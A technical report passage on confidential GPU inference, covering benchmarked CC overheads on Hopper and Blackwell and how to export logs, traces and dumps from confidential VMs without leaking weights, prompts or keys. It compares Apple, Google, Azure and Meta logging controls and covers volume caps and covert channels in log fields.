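In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on one H100 in Google's cloud. They report that throughput dropped by 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B with CC on, but they calculated these percentages relative to the slower CC result. Relative to the speed with CC off, the baseline used in the B200 study, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

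Other Hopper results are similar. Verma and Drean suggest allowing for a loss of about 14% on a busy Hopper server, and Yin and Wang's H200 lost 11%. All of these losses are far above the 1% to 3% that Asad and Grunseid report for well-configured B200 systems. Hopper itself is unlikely to explain the gap, since launches slow down less on Hopper than on Blackwell. The serving software is a more likely explanation, but Wang and colleagues do not say which software they used. They also did not record transfer times, GPU utilisation or kernel times, and acknowledge that they cannot attribute the slowdown to a particular cause.

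Their latency results show how load can distort a comparison. In one test, Mistral-7B received ten requests per second, and CC increased the average wait for the first token by 21.8%, from 280 to 341 seconds. In another test, the same server completed only about 1.5 requests per second with CC off. If the requests were similar, they spent most of that wait in a queue, so the result is a poor measure of how quickly the GPU processed each prompt.

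The effect was even larger near the server's limit. With 32 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 2.9 seconds to produce its first token with CC off and 20.8 seconds with it on. At 40 and 50 requests, the difference was only 9.7%. At 32 requests, the server had reached its limit with CC on but still had some capacity left with CC off. An engineer should test several loads in both modes to find where throughput stops rising, because a single measurement near that point can make a moderate loss of capacity look like a severe fault.

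### Questions that still need counters

Timing can identify the slow kernel, and sometimes the slow part of it, but not why it was slow. Performance counters normally help explain that, for example by showing how often a kernel missed the cache. CUPTI can also sample a running kernel and report why its threads were waiting at each line of code. If a new attention kernel takes twice as long as expected, its threads may be waiting for memory, for each other or for a busy arithmetic unit. Each cause needs a different fix, and timing alone can't distinguish them.

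The engineer can usually study these questions with CC off, using substitute weights of the same shapes. Computation inside the GPU runs at almost the same speed in both modes. In Yin and Wang's tests, a large matrix multiplication on a B300 reached 99.8% of its normal speed under CC, and a sequence of 96,000 multiplications took 0.1% longer. Counter readings from a GPU with CC off should therefore apply to most compute-heavy kernels in production.

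Memory-bound kernels need more care. Yin and Wang's memory test ran 9% slower under CC, and they do not explain why. Cache behaviour can also depend on the data, so for a model with expert routing the substitute should replay the real counts. To check whether the two environments match, the engineer can time the kernel in both with the global timer. If the times differ by more than normal variation, it is better to read the counters in devtools mode with the same substitute weights.

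## Getting logs, traces and dumps out safely

A researcher without a shell in the CVM needs some output to find a fault, but CC does not protect data copied out of the CVM. Short records in an agreed format are usually safe to release. Copies of memory, such as core dumps, should stay inside the CVM.

### What each output reveals

The table below ranks outputs from most to least revealing, assuming the weights are the most valuable secret. A researcher who cares most about unreleased test questions should treat error text as seriously as a core dump.

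| Output | What it can reveal | Keep it from | What to release instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full core dump | Weights, activations, prompts and, in a CPU dump, keys | Everyone outside the CVM | The type of fault, the function and the line number |
| Printed tensors | Exact weights or activations | The operator, and the researcher unless the access agreement covers those values | The shape, the number format and a count of invalid values |
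| Error text | Prompts, file paths and tensor shapes | The operator, and the weight owner if it quotes a test question | An error code from a fixed list |
| Allocation snapshot | Layer shapes, and the code that created each tensor | The operator and the researcher, if the design is secret | Total memory in each phase of the job |
| Timeline | Architecture, and the lengths of prompts and answers | The operator and the researcher, if the design is secret | The share of time spent on kernels, copies and waiting |
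| Aggregate metrics | How busy the GPU is, and when | Usually nobody | The same figures, averaged over a minute |

Printed activations can reveal a model's weights. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. If each input has 5,120 values, someone who collects the inputs and outputs for 5,120 suitable tokens can solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. If the layer also has 5,120 outputs, the matrix takes 52 MB at two bytes per weight, and the printed values needed to recover it take at least 105 MB. A few printed vectors therefore reveal little about the weights, though they may reveal something about the prompt.

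The tensor sizes in an allocation snapshot can be enough to reveal a model's design. A block of 52,428,800 bytes suggests a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix of two-byte numbers, and 36 identical groups of blocks suggest 36 layers.

A timeline can identify the program that produced it. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tried to recognise 154 machine-learning programs from the order of their kernels. Sequences of 500 kernels identified the right program 77% of the time, and sequences of 5,000 did so 95% of the time. The method matches a sequence against known programs, so it could not identify a secret architecture, but it might show which public model the architecture most resembles. A timeline also shows how long the model took to read the prompt and how many steps it took to answer, so someone who sees it can roughly estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

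### Outputs that escape by default

Some data leaves the machine without anyone deciding to export it. On an ordinary cluster, the host collects whatever a container prints to the console, so a temporary print statement can send a prompt to the operator. The hypervisor usually provides the virtual machine's serial console, so it can read any boot or driver messages printed there.

In its guide to debugging confidential containers, Red Hat (2025) treats reading a container's logs as untrusted access, like opening a shell. However, its software originally came with a policy that allowed both. A Red Hat development ticket warned that users could accidentally leave remote commands enabled in production, and the company has since finished making the default restrictive. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on Azure* still tells administrators not to use the permissive default in production,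 so they should check which policy their version applies.

Crash reporters are a greater risk because they run when memory is most likely to be written to a file. After a GPU fault, Linux may pass the CPU core dump to a service that stores or uploads it. Some error-tracking libraries also attach the values of local variables to each Python traceback, which may include the prompt. The weight owner should turn off automatic uploads and write all dumps to the CVM's encrypted disk.

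Cloud images often include monitoring agents that forward system logs, and serving programs may send usage statistics. CC does not stop either, since both start from inside the CVM. Red Hat points out that the confidential-container design does not prevent a container from connecting to the outside. A safer arrangement blocks all outgoing connections except to one export service.

An engineer can test for leaks by running the job on mock assets with a unique phrase in the prompt, making it crash, and searching every log and dashboard outside the CVM for the phrase. The test catches only exact copies of the phrase, but careless logging leaks text in that form.

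### What a cap on volume protects

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights because they are so large. A model with 229 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes:

229 billion × 0.5 bytes = 114.5 GB

At 1 MB a day, copying it out would take about 313 years. The cap would also block the accidental export of a full core dump.

The cap has to apply to the combined output of every machine and every route. If 100 CVMs hold the same model, the time needed to export all of it falls to about three years when each is allowed 1 MB a day, and to just over one day when each is allowed 1 GB. Model answers have to count towards the cap too, because a researcher's code that is allowed to return 50 MB of answers a day can put the data there instead of in the log file.

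Small secrets fit easily under any practical cap. At about four characters per token, 1 MB of English text holds 250,000 tokens, or 500 prompts of 500 tokens each. An entire unreleased test set could therefore leave in one day's logs. A description of the model's architecture takes only a few kilobytes.

The most serious leak would be the key that decrypts the weights, which is typically 32 bytes long. The encrypted weights are often on storage that the operator controls, and anyone with a copy of those files needs only the key to read them. Since 1 MB can hold more than 31,000 keys, a volume cap protects the weights only if the researcher's code cannot reach the key. For example, a separate process can load the weights and erase the key from memory before the researcher's code starts.

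### How four deployed systems limit logs

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta each run confidential systems that restrict what engineers can see. Apple and Meta built theirs mainly to hide users' requests from the company itself, which already has the model. Their logging rules are therefore better evidence of how to protect prompts than of how to protect model weights.

| System | What an engineer can see | What enforces the limit |
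|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Logs and metrics that Apple defined in advance | The software has no general logging, shell or debugging tools |
| Google Confidential Space | In production, a return code, plus console output and memory use if the author allows them; in debug, everything | A policy in the container image, and an attestation check on the type of image |
| Azure confidential containers | Console output if the policy allows it; in debug mode, also a shell and stack traces | A security policy that attestation covers |
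| Meta Private Processing | Approved log lines, counters and limited remote diagnostics | Filters that Meta builds into the attested image |

Apple requires server metrics and error logs in its *Private Cloud Compute* to work without undermining privacy, and rules out privileged access for its own reliability staff. Apple, as quoted by Gruber (2024), says the servers have no general-purpose logging mechanism and that only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics" can leave. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has published the source code of its log filter, so outsiders can check it for mistakes. With this design, a failure nobody anticipated may leave almost no trace.

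Google's Confidential Space runs a container on other parties' data while keeping that data from the person who operates the workload. If a job fails in production, Google Cloud tells the operator only that it finished "with a non-zero return code". The container's author can allow more. According to Google Cloud's *Launch policies*, the author's `log_redirect` setting controls whether console output may leave Confidential Space and overrides the operator's choice. By default, only the debug image allows console output to leave. Memory monitoring is also limited to the debug image by default, so a team that expects out-of-memory errors should change that setting before building the container.

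The debug image gives the operator administrator access and keeps the machine running after a failure. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes it as suitable only for non-production data. Data owners can exclude it by requiring a support label, such as `STABLE`, which production images have and debug images lack. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives a one-line check for that label. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed the system and warned that an access policy without this check could let a job on a debug image reach data in Amazon's cloud. A key service that doesn't check for devtools mode creates much the same risk.

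From April 2027, Google will remove the `STABLE` label from an image once it is about six months old. A job on an old image may then lose access to its key even though nothing in the job has changed.

**Microsoft.** In the version for Azure's Kubernetes service, which Microsoft planned to retire in March 2026, reading logs or opening a shell required a new policy and a new deployment, and by then the failed process was gone. Containers also kept their local files in the virtual machine's memory, so a job that wrote long logs could run out of memory and crash. Anyone who keeps raw logs inside a CVM should check where the files are stored and limit their size.

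Microsoft lists Azure Container Instances as one alternative. The manual for its policy generator, *az confcom*, describes options that allow or block console output. These options apply to the whole output stream, so the program has to remove sensitive lines itself. The `--debug-mode` option adds a shell, stack traces and runtime logging, which is far more than an engineer needs to read one error message.

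Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges that logging can conflict with confidentiality and may accidentally leak messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, revised October 2026) describes the most detailed of the four designs. Each application writes full logs to a file inside the CVM. A second program compares every line with a list of approved patterns and exports only the lines that match. The list is part of the attested image, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the measurement. No operating-system logs leave the CVM.

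As an exception, Meta lets the CVM export logs without restriction during start-up, until the CVM creates the encryption key for its connections with users. It cannot return to this phase later. Many failures occur during start-up, before any user data has arrived. The same approach would work for a research job if the unrestricted phase ended before the weight key arrived. Engineers would get full logs of driver and attestation failures, but not of faults in loading the weights.

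To diagnose later problems, operators can send a small set of fixed commands to a diagnostic service inside the CVM. The service limits how often they can run some of these commands. Its crash reports leave out any stack entry that does not match a known function, because a memory error can put user data in the stack. Routine metrics, such as GPU utilisation, memory, temperature and power, cover the whole system but not individual processes.

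There is little outside evidence on Meta's log filter. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system but did not review the filter. An assessment by NCC Group (2025) covered logging and metrics in the CVM. Meta publishes its images so researchers can look for leaks, but Hess and colleagues note that outsiders cannot rebuild those images from public source code, which makes a full check difficult.

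### Controls on what leaves, and their costs

The simplest control is a fixed format. A failure record might contain the phase of the job, an error code, a layer number and the memory in use, each with a limited set of allowed values. A program can check such a record in milliseconds and release it automatically. However, an unexpected failure appears only as "other", so the researcher needs another way to investigate it.

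Redaction keeps more detail. An error such as "token 50281 is out of range", followed by the prompt, can become "token out of range". Removing known secrets from free text is unreliable because the filter has to match every form a secret might take. Exporting only approved phrases, as Meta does, is safer, but someone has to update the list when a library changes its wording. Red Hat suggests running the redaction in a sidecar (a helper container beside the main job) that then sends the cleaned logs to an outside server.

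Human reviewers can judge context, but they read slowly. A daily cap of 1 MB allows more text than one person can review in a working day, because 1 MB of English is about 170,000 words and takes more than eleven hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers also can't judge a binary trace by looking at it. Their time is better spent on short error reports and the scripts that produce them.

A script can often analyse the raw file inside the CVM and export only the result. Instead of a timeline, the researcher might receive "GPU idle for 31% of each step; longest gap follows the copy to the CPU". For a core dump, the output could be the fault type and source line. However, the script's author has to choose the right things to report in advance, and a new question may need another review.

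Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one value among about a million, so the weight owner should limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

Red Hat describes a sidecar that would let the researcher explore a live process. It accepts remote logins with one particular key, so a trusted developer can log in but the cluster's administrator cannot. Anyone who logs in may be able to read the job's data, so this method suits the weight owner's engineer.

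Teams should build their own version of Red Hat's example. The article prints the sample image's private key, so anyone could log in to a container that uses it. The sample policy also identifies one permitted image by a tag, which can later point to different software. It also allows `SetPolicyRequest`, which may let the host replace the policy. A production policy should identify images by their cryptographic hash and deny that request.

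Delaying and rounding the data can hide smaller clues. If logs leave once a day in a mixed batch, the operator cannot easily match a line to a particular request. Fixed-size messages also help, since encryption does not hide length. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's system did not mask the size of model outputs. Delay is a problem during an outage, when engineers need the logs immediately.

Rounding works less well against someone who can run many tests. Suppose the export rounds memory use to the nearest 0.1 GB. A researcher who adds 1 MB at a time and notes when the rounded figure changes can work out the original size to within about 1 MB.

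### Combining counters from many GPUs

McDougall and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and NVIDIA designed Penrose to show chip designers how customers use their GPUs without revealing what any one customer runs. It hides individual measurements by combining them with data from many other users.

Each GPU measures one kernel in every 10,000. After 10,000 measurements, it sorts the readings into a histogram, encrypts the count in each bin, and sends the result through the anonymity network Tor to a server. The server never decrypts anything. The encryption scheme, Paillier, allows it to add two numbers by multiplying their encrypted forms:

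Enc(a) × Enc(b) mod n² = Enc(a + b)

If one GPU counts 40 readings in a bin and another counts 25, the chip designer decrypts only the total, 65. The scheme assumes that the server and the designer do not cooperate, because together they could use the designer's key to decrypt the individual histograms.

On A100 GPUs, the sampling slowed programs by 0.045% on average and by at most 7%. Sampling one kernel in 1,000 raised the average slowdown to 7.55%. On a 32-GPU test system, the combined histograms had an average error of 1.12%. In a simulation, the larger deployment of 100,000 GPUs covered more than 99% of the kernels in up to 2,000 popular programs within a day.

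Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular user contributed. In the researchers' experiments, the noise spoiled the fine detail that chip designers need, so they relied on encryption and anonymity instead. This is a reasonable trade-off when thousands of people run the same program, but if only one person runs it, the total is that person's data.

The histograms can still reveal a good deal about a model. For Llama-3-405B, readings of how much of the time the GPU's matrix units were active clustered at 60% while the model processed prompts and at 6% while it generated answers. Across eight models, the peak during prompt processing ranged from 11% to 64%. A histogram from a single closed model might therefore help someone identify the model or work out how its owner runs it.

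A lone researcher with one failing job would gain very little from Penrose, even without the privacy problem:

- A GPU sends its first histogram after 100 million kernels. At the average of 30 microseconds each, that takes about 50 minutes, so a job that crashes after ten minutes sends nothing.
- A faulty kernel that runs once has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample. The job would have to run about 46,000 times for a 99% chance of catching it.
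- Histograms discard the order of events, which is often what explains a crash or a stall.
- Penrose needs performance counters, which CC-on mode disables.

### Hiding data in permitted fields

Fixed formats are much better at preventing accidental leaks than deliberate ones. If the researcher's code sets a field's value, it can use that value to encode other information. An error code, a retry count or the order of the records can each carry part of a message while looking normal to a reviewer.

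The number of possible records limits how much data can leave this way. Suppose each record contains one of 8 phases, 64 error codes, 64 layer numbers and about 1,830 memory sizes. There are then roughly 60 million possible records, so each can carry about 26 bits, and 1,000 records a day can carry about 3.2 KB. At that rate, copying out the 114.5 GB model would take almost 100,000 years, but a 256-bit key would fit in ten records. If records also had a free-text field of 1,000 characters, a single record could carry the key.

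The weight owner can reduce this risk by having trusted code fill in the fields. For example, a supervising process can read memory use from the driver instead of accepting a figure from the researcher's program. The program can still send a signal by changing how much memory it uses, but this is slower and easier to notice. The program can leak far less data still if the owner releases one record per failed job instead of a continuous stream.

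Numeric data needs the same care as text. Meta exports its application counters without further filtering inside the CVM, reasoning that they contain only numbers and no user data. That is defensible for code Meta's own engineers wrote and reviewed, but it would be unsafe for code from a visiting researcher, who could store part of a prompt or key in a counter.

The researcher faces the same risk from the weight owner. The owner's serving software handles every test question, and its logs may go straight back to the owner. Before sending unreleased questions, the researcher should ask that those logs pass through the same filters and that someone independent of the owner review the code that writes them.
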